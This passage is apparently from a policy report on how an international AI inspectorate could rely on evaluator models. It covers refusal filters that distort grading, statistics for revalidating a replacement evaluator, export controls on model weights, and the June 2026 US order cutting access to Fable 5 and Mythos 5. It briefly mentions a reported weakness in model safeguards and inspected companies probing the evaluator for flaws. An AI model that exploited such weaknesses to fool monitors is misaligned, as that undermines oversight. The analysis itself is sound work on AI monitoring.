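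Mercor measured how well Fable 5 did the work, but an evaluator model mostly grades another model's work, so the size of the drop can't be assumed to apply to grading. The pattern probably does apply, since the filter screens the request whatever the user wants done with it. An evaluator that searched a data centre's logs for signs of an undeclared training run would be doing something close to the fault-finding tasks. One that compared a company's written declarations with its published policies would probably have been unaffected.

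A change of this kind is easy to miss in an overall average. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes two ways that Vals AI, another testing company, scored Fable 5 at launch. The overall score was 75.14% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 74.92% when Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the second method lowered the score from 93.18% to 55.56%. An inspectorate that tracked only its evaluator's average score could overlook a sharp drop in biology, one of the areas where a missed danger would matter most.

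Simple software errors could make this worse. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the API returns a refusal as a normal response with a marker attached. If the inspectorate's software ignored the marker and looked only for reported violations, it would count a case that the evaluator had refused to read as clean. UK AISI has dealt with a related problem in Inspect, its software for testing models. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, Inspect records which model produced each answer when a request falls back to another Claude model.

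Some changes make a model more useful. On 7 August Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology filter, which cut the number of biology requests passed to another model by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). By then the substitute model was Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. These changes benefited doctors and students, but an inspectorate using Fable 5 would have had biology verdicts from different mixtures of models in July and late August, all recorded under the same model name.

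Providers also change the settings that customers can control. One of these, temperature, controls how random a model's choice of words is. Graders often set it low so that the same question gets nearly the same answer each time. Anthropic removed temperature and two related settings from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, and Google deprecated the same three in July. Without them, an inspectorate would have to run each case through the evaluator several times and take the majority verdict, which multiplies the cost.

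An inspectorate can catch some changes itself by giving the evaluator the same control cases every day. With 50 control cases, it would miss a change that altered 10% of verdicts at random only about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰), but it would miss one that altered 1% about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). Real changes, like Fable 5's, are not random, so the control cases should include many from subjects that providers tend to filter. Ordinary variation between runs will also cause false alarms.

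### Why a new evaluator needs testing against the old one

Suppose that in 2030 the evaluator flags 20% of a company's test transcripts as possible violations, and in 2031 a newer evaluator flags 25%. The company may have become more careless, or only the evaluator may have changed. If the inspectorate could not tell which, it could say little about whether compliance was getting better or worse, and a company accused of backsliding could attribute the increase to the new evaluator.

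Repeating a disputed test raises a similar problem, because a different evaluator may reach a different verdict on the same evidence. The disagreement would be hard to explain to a council that has to vote on the original finding, even though it would not prove that finding wrong.

Revalidation tests whether a replacement evaluator's findings are comparable with the old one's. The simplest method is to have both models judge the same archived cases under the same instructions. The figures below are invented and cover 400 cases.

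| | New model flags | New model does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old model flags** | 65 | 15 | 80 |
| **Old model does not flag** | 35 | 285 | 320 |
| **Total** | 100 | 300 | 400 |

The two models agree on 65 + 285 = 350 cases, or 87.5%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because most cases are innocent, and a model that never flagged anything would still agree with the old one on 320 cases, or 80%.

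Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much better the agreement is than chance. The old model flags 20% of cases and the new one 25%. If they did so independently, both would flag 0.20 × 0.25 = 5% of cases and neither would flag 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%, so they would agree on 65% by chance alone. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible:

κ = (0.875 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.64

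A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The model that never flags anything would score 0. By a common rule of thumb, values from 0.61 to 0.80 show substantial agreement, but an inspectorate whose findings could lead to penalties might reasonably want a higher value.

Kappa doesn't show whether one model is stricter than the other. McNemar's test does, and it uses only the 50 cases on which the models disagree. If they were equally strict, each disagreement would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss, and the expected split would be 25 to 25. The actual split is 35 to 15. The test statistic is the squared difference divided by the number of disagreements:

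(35 − 15)² / (35 + 15) = 400 / 50 = 8.0

If the models were equally strict, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 5 times in 1,000 (p ≈ 0.005). The new model is therefore stricter, flagging 5 percentage points more cases (95% confidence interval roughly 1.6 to 8.4 points). The change of evaluator could explain the whole increase in the example of 2030 and 2031.

An inspectorate needs both measures. If the disagreements had split 25 to 25, McNemar's statistic would have been zero, even though the models would still have disagreed about 50 cases. The p-value assumes that the cases are independent. If all 400 came from a handful of inspections, they would contain less information than 400 independent cases, and the true p-value would be higher.

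Neither measure shows which model is right. The stricter model may be finding real problems that the other misses, or it may be raising more false alarms, so officials have to read the 50 disputed cases, preferably without knowing which model flagged which. They should also read some of the cases where the models agree, because both can make the same mistake.

The table also suggests how a change of evaluator would affect past findings. The new model does not flag 15 of the 80 cases that the old model flagged, and each of those could lead to an appeal. It also flags 35 cases that the old model passed, some of which may concern states that the inspectorate has already cleared. It would be sensible to decide before the change whether such results can reopen a closed case, because afterwards every member will know whom the rule favours.

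### When the old model disappears first

McNemar's test requires a verdict from both the old and the new model on each case. If the old model becomes unavailable before it has judged the 400 cases, nobody can fill in the table or get the counts of 35 and 15 that the test needs.

The total number of flags from each model would not show how often the two agree. If the old model flags 80 of 400 cases and the new one flags 100 of the same cases, their agreement could be as low as 55%, if they never flag the same case, or as high as 95%, if the new model flags everything the old one did and 20 cases more. The inspectorate also could not rely on comparing the old model's last 400 cases with the new model's first 400. With flag rates of 20% and 25%, the usual test gives a p-value of about 0.09, which is too weak to establish that anything has changed. Even a clear difference could come from the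 cases rather than the model.

If the inspectorate has saved each transcript, the exact instructions and the old evaluator's verdict, it can still give the new evaluator the same transcripts and instructions and compare the verdicts. This works only for grading finished transcripts. When the old evaluator played an attacker or a user, its questions shaped the conversation, and the saved records don't show what it would have asked a different model.

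Saved verdicts also rarely show how consistently the old model judged the same case. Suppose a second run would change its verdict on 20 of the 400 cases. Some of the 50 disagreements would then be random variation, and the new model would match the old one more closely than 87.5% suggests. The lopsided split would still need explaining, because random variation between two equally strict models should go in both directions about equally often. Measuring the old model's consistency requires running it on the cases again before it is retired.

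Human review takes longer than computing in revalidation. If two officials each spent half a day on every disputed case, 50 cases would take 50 person-days, or a working week for a team of ten. A prepared inspectorate could fit that into Anthropic's 60 days, with time left to adjust its instructions and try again. It could hardly do all of this in the 14 days that Google gave users of Gemini 4 Argon.

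The inspectorate could, however, begin revalidation when a new model comes out rather than wait for a retirement notice, and it would then usually have ample time. For example, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026 and says that it will not retire Fable 5.1 before September 2027, so both should be available for about ten months. The inspectorate should also keep using the old evaluator until the new one has passed, because new models can disappear too. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 three days after releasing it.

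## Export controls on model weights and the 2025 AI diffusion rule

To protect itself from retirements and unannounced changes, an inspectorate could ask its provider for a copy of the evaluator's weights. An American provider that sends the copy to Europe is exporting it, so the US government can require a licence. The Biden administration introduced this requirement for the most advanced models in January 2025, in the AI diffusion rule. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it left the text in the regulations. The rule still shows in detail how a government might decide whether an inspectorate can have its own copy of a model.

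### Which models the rule covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, runs export controls on civilian and dual-use items. It gives each controlled item a classification number, which exporters use to check whether they need a licence. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI diffusion rule, tightened controls on advanced chips and created a number, 4E091, for the weights of AI models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations.

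BIS used the number of training operations as a rough measure of a model's ability, and accepted that better measures might appear. According to the technical notes, a simple network with N weights uses 2N operations to process each piece of training data forward through the network and 4N to go back, so training on D pieces takes 6ND operations. Training a model with 1 trillion weights on 20 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read) would take 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is over the threshold. Training it on 15 trillion tokens would take 9 × 10²⁵, which is under the threshold.

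The threshold was about double the compute used to train the most advanced models of the time, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), so the rule affected no existing model. Training runs have grown since, and a leading closed model of late 2026 could well exceed the threshold. The threshold is a hundred times the level at which the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft treaty would ban new training runs. New models trained within the treaty's limit would normally fall outside 4E091, but the ISIA would mainly be choosing among older models, the best of which might be covered.

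A provider could not always avoid the threshold by building a smaller model for the inspectorate. Companies often train small models on text generated by a large one. If more than 10% of the small model's training operations use unpublished data from a single large model, the exporter must add the operations used to generate that data to the small model's total. If the large model's weights are also unpublished, the exporter must add the operations used to train it as well. A small grading model trained with only 10²⁴ operations could therefore count as a model of more than 2 × 10²⁶, because it was trained on the output of a model that large.

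The control does not apply to open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights. BIS judged that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks for the time being, partly because the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. Anyone may train a published model further without bringing it under 4E091, as long as the extra training stays within 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the total, whichever is higher. So an inspectorate could adapt an open model for grading and send it to all its offices without a licence under this rule.

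Closed models are also exempt if they were trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best published model. BIS reasoned that nobody would steal such a model when an equally good one was free. This second exclusion covers more models as open models improve. It helps an inspectorate little, though, because the main reason to want a closed model as an evaluator is that it is better than the open ones.

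### The three groups of countries

Covered weights need a licence for every destination, including close US allies. The country groups determine who can use an exception and how BIS treats an application.

| Group | Members | Treatment of covered weights |
|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 favoured places | No licence needed if the recipient stores the weights securely |
| Second | All other countries, including Austria and Switzerland | Licence needed, and BIS presumes that it will refuse |
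| Third | 22 countries, including China, Russia and Iran, plus Macau | Licence needed, and BIS presumes that it will refuse; organisations from the first group cannot use the exception to keep a copy there |

The rule lists the 18 favoured places in supplement no. 5 to part 740 of the export regulations. Twelve are in Europe: Belgium, the Netherlands, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Ireland, the United Kingdom, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The other six are Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. BIS chose them because their governments had taken steps against the diversion of advanced technology and their companies could make good use of it. Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members are on the list.

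Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses an application unless the applicant persuades it otherwise. The preamble is inconsistent about when this applies. In one passage BIS said it would presume denial for every application involving weights, and in another that it would presume approval for the favoured places. The operative text, reproduced in the AI law database AGORA as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), sets a presumption of denial only for recipients headquartered outside the favoured places.

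### A copy for Vienna, Geneva or The Hague

Suppose the ISIA is choosing between Vienna, Geneva and The Hague for its headquarters, and wants an American provider to send it a copy of a covered model. The diffusion rule would make some of these cities better choices than others, even though all three have long hosted international organisations.

The provider would first classify the model itself, using official guidance, or ask BIS to classify it. If 4E091 covered the model, the provider would look for a licence exception, which is a standing permission to export without applying. BIS created one that applies to weights, Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA), for organisations whose own or parent company's headquarters are in the first group of countries. If the exception did not apply, the provider would have to apply to BIS for a licence. BIS reviews applications with other departments.

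| Headquarters | Is the host country favoured? | Can the provider use AIA? | Is a licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna | No | No | Yes, with a presumption of denial |
| Geneva | No | No | Yes, with a presumption of denial |
| The Hague | Yes | Yes, if the ISIA meets the security conditions | No, if AIA applies |

The exception depends on where the ISIA has its headquarters, not on where it keeps the copy. An ISIA based in Vienna could not qualify by renting a server room in The Hague. Under AIA, organisations from the first group may store weights anywhere outside the third, so an ISIA based in The Hague could keep its copy in Vienna.

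Even if based in The Hague, the ISIA could not be certain of qualifying for the exception. BIS evidently wrote it with companies in mind, since the text refers to an "ultimate parent company", which an intergovernmental body does not have. The exception sets no conditions on an organization's member states, so on a plain reading the ISIA would qualify even with China as a member. BIS might well have disagreed, and a provider facing penalties for a mistake would probably have asked BIS for a written answer before relying on the exception.

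The security conditions would also be hard for an international body to accept. The ISIA would have to keep the weights on machines that no other organisation used, log all use of the model, and limit how fast data could leave each interface so that nobody could copy the weights unnoticed. The server core could not have windows. An assessor accredited by a US government programme would have to certify the site every year and make the certificate available to BIS. International organisations usually insist that no government may enter or search their premises, so the ISIA would have to negotiate terms for admitting the assessor. It would also have to keep the logs from revealing an inspected company's secrets to the assessor.

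The staffing conditions are even more awkward. AIA requires background checks on everyone with unescorted access to the data centre, and the operator must exclude people who have worked for the government, armed forces or intelligence service of a country in the third group. If China joined the agreement, it would expect some of its nationals to work in the secretariat, and many of the best qualified would have worked for the Chinese state. The ISIA could let them use the evaluator without entering the server room, but China might reasonably object to an inspectorate that kept only certain nationalities away from its main tool.

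The ISIA also could not take its copy into a Chinese data centre for an inspection, because AIA does not cover the third group. The provider or the ISIA would need a separate licence for the trip. The ISIA would have to apply long before the inspection, and the application could reveal which country the ISIA planned to visit.

If BIS granted a licence to export a model's weights to Vienna or Geneva, the licence would generally last four years. But providers now replace their models about once a year, so the ISIA would probably need several licences in that time, and the home state could refuse any of them. The ISIA could try to obtain a licence in advance for a copy held in escrow.

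**Under this rule, an inspectorate in Vienna could use a covered model over the internet but would probably not be allowed a copy.** BIS deliberately put no new restrictions on API access. An American provider could keep the weights in its own secure data centre in Austria and serve the ISIA from there, because the provider's headquarters would be in the first group. This arrangement lets the home state share a model's benefits with foreigners without losing control of it, but it leaves the inspectorate dependent on the form of access that is easiest to cut off.

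### Models trained outside the United States

The ISIA could not necessarily avoid these restrictions by choosing a provider in another country. BIS extended 4E091 to weights produced abroad with advanced chips or computers that are subject to US export rules. According to BIS, many foreign developers of advanced models were using such chips.

If a French company trains a closed model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations on American-designed chips in France, it needs a US licence to send the weights to an ISIA in Vienna, even though neither party is American and the weights never pass through the United States. If the ISIA is in The Hague, the company can use licence exception AIA instead. The controls still apply if the model is trained further on other hardware, because the rule treats a modified version as the same kind of item.

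This would be difficult to enforce because customs officers don't inspect a file sent from Paris to Vienna. But a developer that needs a steady supply of American chips has a strong reason to comply. An inspectorate that wanted an evaluator beyond the reach of the US rule would have to check both where the model's provider was based and what hardware the model was trained on.

### The exception for international inspectors

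US export law already makes special provision for some inspectorates through an exception known as GOV, in section 740.11 of the export regulations. As of June 2026, the exception named the IAEA; Euratom, which carries out nuclear safeguards in the European Union; and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), according to the eCFR's *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The eCFR is a continuously updated online edition of the regulations, but not the official legal one.

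The exception lets suppliers send equipment and software to the IAEA's headquarters in Vienna, or its field offices in Toronto and Tokyo, for official safeguards work. The IAEA can then take them to any country, provided it keeps control of them and brings them back when it no longer needs them. An AI inspectorate would want much the same terms for an evaluator model.

However, even the IAEA probably could not have used GOV to obtain covered weights. The part of the exception that covers the IAEA applies to "commodities or software", but BIS classified weights as technology, the third category in US export law. The E in 4E091 marks an item as technology, and the notes to the entry use the same word. Exporters have to follow this legal classification, even though an engineer may see a file of weights as software.

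The OPCW's part allows suppliers to send the technology the OPCW needs to maintain, repair and operate its inspection equipment and software, to train its inspectors, and to deal with an inspection site. A supplier could argue that an evaluator's weights are technology for operating the inspection software. This argument seems weak, because the weights perform most of the evaluation and the software around them does little without them.

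Another part of GOV allows exports to "cooperating governments", a group of US partners, and to civil organisations made up entirely of such governments. An inspectorate that included China would not qualify. The regulation gives the United Nations and the World Bank as examples of organisations that do not qualify because their members include other governments.

Another part of GOV covers cooperative programmes between the US government and an international organisation, whatever the organisation's membership. There must be an agreement in force or an arrangement in operation, the exporter must have a contract with a US agency, and the head of that agency, or the head's appointee, must authorise the export in writing. The diffusion rule's amended general limits on exceptions appear to leave this part of GOV available for covered weights, although BIS wrote in the rule's preamble that AIA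 was the only exception available for 4E091. An inspectorate could have asked BIS to settle the point. Even with a favourable answer, it would depend on a US agency to sponsor the export, which would be uncomfortable if the inspection concerned an American company.

A better solution would be to add the AI inspectorate to GOV by name. The new paragraph would need to:

- cover model weights expressly, along with the software and technology needed to run them;
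- let the inspectorate take a copy to any inspection site and bring it back, as the IAEA can with its equipment;
- apply to new versions of the evaluator without a fresh application;
- set security conditions that an international body with staff from many countries can meet.

BIS could make or reverse this change quickly, because US law exempts its export rules from the usual requirements for public notice and comment. An inspectorate's access would therefore be safer if Congress put the exception into a statute, or if the United States promised in a treaty to keep it.

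### Arguments for and against the control

The main argument for controlling weights is that nobody can take them back once someone has a copy. Whoever obtains the weights can reproduce them, send them anywhere, and remove safeguards far more easily than a customer using an API. BIS gave the example of a terrorist organisation that could obtain an advanced model's weights once and then use all of the model's capabilities permanently. It also argued that the control would be effective because an adversary without the weights would have to train its own model, which takes thousands of advanced chips.

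This argument applies to an inspectorate too, because its copy would be a valuable target for thieves whatever its purpose. But the argument supports strict security wherever the copy is kept. It gives little reason to treat a well-guarded server room in Vienna differently from an identical one in The Hague, or to base the decision on the location of the headquarters.

Another objection to the threshold is that the number of operations is a poor guide to what a model can do. Better methods let developers train more capable models with the same number of operations, so a dangerous model could fall below 10²⁶. BIS had acknowledged that its measure was a proxy, and chose one that exporters could calculate before a model was finished.

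In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, saying the requirements would stifle American innovation, burden companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. The chipmaker Nvidia had called the rule government overreach, and the European Commission had objected to the unequal treatment of EU members. These complaints were mostly about chips, which the rule rationed for countries in the second group. Weights received much less attention, partly because no model had yet reached the rule's threshold.

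The reversal is therefore weak evidence that the US government has lost interest in controlling weights. A future rule could drop the limits on chips, keep 4E091 and satisfy most of the critics.

### An unenforced rule that is still in the regulations

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. The department told its enforcement officers not to apply it and promised a formal notice and a later replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

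BIS can repeal a regulation only by publishing another rule, and a year after its press release it had not done so. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the announcement itself counted as a rule. The GAO answered on 12 May 2026, in a decision that the law firm Pillsbury has analysed.

The GAO found that the announcement's planned rescission was not yet a final action, so Congress had nothing to review. But the instruction not to enforce the diffusion rule counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act, because it suspended the licensing requirements for every company at once. The Act requires agencies to send new rules to Congress and the GAO before they take effect, and BIS had not sent this one. Pillsbury concluded that the diffusion rule remained legally in effect, although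 BIS was still not enforcing it.

Pillsbury thought that a formal rescission might follow soon. Unless BIS has issued one since, a provider in late 2026 still legally needs a licence to send covered weights to Vienna, but the government has said that it will not punish a provider for sending them without one. This is an uncertain basis for an inspectorate's main tool, because the government has five years to bring a case. A later administration could in principle penalise a provider in 2031 for a copy it sent in December 2026. The provider could argue that it had relied on the government's announcement, but its lawyers might not want to depend on that defence.

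General Prohibition 10 of the US export regulations also forbids other companies from dealing in an item they know was exported unlawfully. A cloud company or maintenance contractor might therefore refuse to work with the inspectorate's copy if it was exported unlawfully, even if the provider had been willing to send it.

If BIS rescinds the rule, 4E091 will disappear and the regulations will probably return to what they were before January 2025, when they had no specific control on model weights. The government could still stop an export in other ways, as its June 2026 order to Anthropic showed.

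### Whether Chinese law could reach a model's weights

An inspectorate that chose a Chinese evaluator would face two sets of controls. The first is a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. In August 2020 the Chinese government added several kinds of AI to the restricted part of the catalogue, including speech synthesis, interactive interfaces and systems that recommend content to users. ByteDance was then under American pressure to sell TikTok's US business, and the change gave Beijing a say over whether the sale could include TikTok's recommendation algorithm.

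The 2020 additions did not mention large language models or their weights. Officials might interpret the entry on interactive interfaces to include a model that holds conversations, or they could add a new entry. The TikTok case suggests that they can do this during a negotiation.

Under China's licensing procedure, a company that wants to export a restricted technology must obtain a letter of intent from the authorities before it begins substantive negotiations with the foreign customer. After the parties sign a contract, the company needs a licence before the contract takes effect. If the catalogue covered an evaluator's weights, an inspectorate could not begin substantive negotiations for a copy until the Chinese government had agreed in principle.

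The second set of controls comes from China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020. It covers dual-use technology and other items related to national security. The government can place temporary controls on an unlisted item for up to two years, and can notify an exporter that a particular transaction needs a licence. The law also applies when a Chinese company supplies a controlled item to a foreign organisation, so giving international inspectors a copy of a controlled model could count as an export even if the copy stays in a Chinese data centre.

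The American rule at least let a provider calculate whether its model was covered. Under Chinese law, coverage would depend largely on how officials read a general description or judged a risk to national security, and a provider would have little reason to challenge their decisions. An inspectorate would therefore need a written decision from the Chinese government before relying on a copy of a closed Chinese model.

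However, Chinese developers have published the weights of many of their models. An inspectorate that has downloaded one can keep running it even if Beijing later restricts exports, and 4E091 does not apply to published weights. But Beijing could stop the developer from publishing the next version, and the inspectorate's copy would gradually fall behind the models that inspectors had to test.

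## Export controls on access to a model and the June 2026 order to Anthropic

The diffusion rule controlled copies of a model's weights but did not restrict customers' use of the model over the internet. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department went further and required a licence before any foreigner could use two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even through an API. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer that evening, and the public did not get Fable 5 back until 1 July. The US government had never used export controls in this way, and the order is the closest precedent for how a home state might cut off an inspectorate's access to a model.

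### From release to return

Anthropic released the two models on 9 June. The Commerce Department's letter reached the company at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter barred every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Kahn (2026) reported the shutdown in Fortune at 12:25 the next morning, so Anthropic announced the worldwide shutdown within about seven hours of receiving the letter.

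Americans lost the models too, because Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, as The Next Web (2026) reported. An API key identifies an account rather than the person using it, and the account may belong to an American company with programmers in several countries, or to one that passes the model's answers on to its own customers. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners living in the United States.

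An inspectorate that used Fable 5 as its evaluator would have lost access to it on a Friday evening, with tests still running. When a model is retired, officials have 60 days or more to compare it with a replacement. In this case they would have had a few hours, and no reason to expect that they would need to use them.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter. It exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The partners were US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fortune (2026) noted that the letter did not mention any change to the restrictions on Fable 5.

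On 30 June Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 was available again worldwide the next day (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services regained access soon afterwards.

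The episode lasted 19 days, which would take up almost two thirds of the 30 days that the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft treaty allows for reviewing a planned training run.

### The government's reason and Anthropic's reply

The government feared that users could get around the models' safeguards, and that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could then misuse the models. The worry began when another US company told senior officials about research into a weakness in the safeguards, according to Mayer Brown.

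Anthropic replied on the day of the order that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that it had received only verbal evidence. It had reviewed a report that it believed had prompted the order, and judged the results minor and achievable with other public models. It also argued that no provider can currently make safeguards that never fail, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop almost all new releases. Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe models, but wanted that power to rest on a statute, with a fair and transparent process.

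Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement, because the government has not published its evidence and Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem. The company added a stricter cybersecurity filter before Fable 5 returned, but this could mean either that the weakness was serious or that a new filter was a condition of the model's return.

Anthropic's point about imperfect safeguards matters for an inspectorate whichever side was right. If every model has some weakness of this kind, a home state that wants a security reason to cut off access can usually find one. The state may not even have to look, because a company under inspection could search for a flaw in the evaluator and report it to the government. That report might be accurate.

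Testing a model with the government before release offers limited protection against an export control order. Anthropic received the order three days after releasing Fable 5, even though it had worked in the weeks before launch with the US government, AISI and private organisations, which spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the model's safeguards.

### Who lost access and who kept it

Anthropic said the order would not affect its other models, so customers could switch to an older one the same night. An inspectorate could also have kept working with an older model, but without revalidation it could not have treated the results as comparable with those from the model it had lost.

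| User | From 12 June | From 26 June | From 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers of Fable 5, American and foreign | No access | No access | Access again from 1 July |
| US organisations approved as trusted partners | No access to Mythos 5 | Access to Mythos 5, foreign employees included | No licence needed |
| ENISA | Talks about access to Mythos interrupted | Not covered by the exemption for US organisations | No licence needed; began testing Mythos 5 in September |
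| Holders of the earlier Mythos Preview | Apparently kept access | Apparently kept access | Apparently kept access |
| Customers of Anthropic's other models | Kept access | Kept access | Kept access |

European customers lost Fable 5 along with everybody else. ENISA had only just received its offer of Mythos and lost the chance to use it. American organisations then got Mythos 5 back first. ENISA serves 27 friendly states but had no priority over US companies that defend power stations or banks, so an inspectorate with China among its members could hardly expect better treatment.

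It is less clear whether the order covered Mythos Preview. Anthropic's statement implies that the vetted organisations could keep using it, but the letter of 30 June lifted the licence requirement for "the Mythos or Fable models", which could include the earlier version. Anthropic evidently read the order more narrowly, and nothing suggests that the government objected. A more cautious provider might have read it broadly and cut those customers off too.

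None of this was aimed at a body that checks compliance with an agreement. The order is strong evidence of how quickly and widely a cutoff can take effect, but it is only weak evidence of whether a government would impose one to stop an inspection. The order also applied to a model that had been on sale for three days. A government might hesitate longer to cut off a model that an inspectorate had used as an evaluator for a year, although doing so would also cause more damage.

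The shutdown may have ended sooner because it also cut off Americans. Those who had lost Fable 5 had a reason to complain to their own government, and at least one went to court. If providers learn to verify each user's nationality, a similar order could leave Americans' access intact, and foreign users would then have less American support for restoring theirs.

### The legal basis for the order

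The Commerce Department used an is-informed letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one named company without a general rule. The department can send such a letter without first publishing a draft, inviting comments or holding a hearing. According to Mayer Brown, the letter to Anthropic relied on two provisions.

Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports. BIS can do so when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

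To justify the order on these grounds, the government has to treat an AI model as an item under the export regulations, treat use of the model over the internet as an export, and show that the risk supports a ban on access by foreigners everywhere. Each step is open to challenge.

The first difficulty is that BIS had previously applied its rules to weights, while the letter seems to cover the model itself. The Act defines technology as information necessary for developing, producing or using some other item, and the letter did not identify any such item. The regulations do mention "models" in their definition of technology, but Mayer Brown traces the word back to at least 1996, long before systems like Fable 5 existed.

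The claim about internet access conflicts with BIS's advice. In 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations, and it confirmed this in 2014. Mayer Brown lists a third opinion, from 2011, and found all three still on BIS's website at the end of June. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley, explains that a company could generally host software on an American server and let foreigners use it without exporting anything, provided that they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

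An ordinary API customer fits that description well. An official in Vienna sends text to a server in Virginia and receives text back, while the model's weights stay in Virginia. If the three opinions are right, no export has taken place.

The government could answer that when a model writes working attack code, the customer receives something new, which might count as controlled technology even though the weights never move. Mayer Brown suggests a similar reading, in which BIS wanted to address what these models could produce for hackers and made no claim over AI models in general. This reading would protect most customers better than it would protect an inspectorate, because an inspectorate's evaluator has to devise attacks on the models it tests. An inspectorate might reduce the risk by using one model to play the attacker and another only to grade transcripts, so that it would keep the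 grader if the government restricted the attacker.

The order's geographical reach is also hard to defend. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in certain countries, yet the letter required a licence for every foreign person in the world, whatever the use. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but calls the worldwide requirement "without precedent". *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Egan, 2026), by a former legal adviser at the National Security Council and the State Department, also describes the controls as unprecedented.

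An order directed at one inspectorate would avoid some of these weaknesses. Section 744.22 refers to specific exports, which suits a letter naming a single customer. Officials could argue that Chinese staff at the inspectorate might pass the model's output to Chinese military intelligence, without having to claim that every Canadian programmer posed the same danger. The provider could comply by revoking one key. The letter might also stay private, because BIS does not normally publish is-informed letters. The inspectorate would then depend on its provider to explain why the key had stopped working.

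The legal basis of the June order was doubtful, but Anthropic obeyed it the same evening while publicly disagreeing with it. A wilful breach of US export controls can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison, so other providers would probably also obey such an order immediately and dispute it afterwards.

### The Legion LegalTech suit

The legal questions nearly reached a court. Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for legal drafting and case management, sued the federal government in Washington on 23 June. It asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction against its enforcement, according to The Next Web.

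TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reported that Legion had built Fable 5 into its products and employed developers who worked remotely from Canada. Legion blamed only the government, arguing that Anthropic had acted only under threat of enforcement. It also argued that no existing export classification covered access to a model in the cloud. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and said the government had exceeded several statutes, including the Export Control Reform Act.

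Legion told the court that each day without the model disrupted its product and operations. Some of this claimed harm is open to doubt because, by the calculation in Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S.*, Fable 5 had been available for only a little over three days. An inspectorate would have a more convincing claim if it had used an evaluator for a year and could show which inspections had stopped.

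Legion dropped the case once its access returned. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* notes that Legion's lawyers discussed the dismissal with Law360, a legal news service. No judge ruled on whether a model is an item or whether API access is an export, so the government can make the same arguments again.

Timing would be a problem for any customer that sued. Legion filed its complaint 11 days after the order, and the government withdrew the order a week later. Few lawsuits reach judgment in 18 days, so a customer would need an emergency injunction, which judges are reluctant to grant against a government that cites national security. American courts can sometimes decide a dispute that has already ended, if it is likely to happen again and always ends too quickly to litigate. Legion withdrew its complaint, so no court decided whether that exception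 applied.

Export-control decisions are difficult to challenge in court even when there is time, because the 2018 Act exempts decisions under it from the ordinary statute on judicial review. A challenger generally has to show that the government exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution. Legion at least had a formal order to challenge, which AISI did not have in September.

### The terms on which the government lifted the controls

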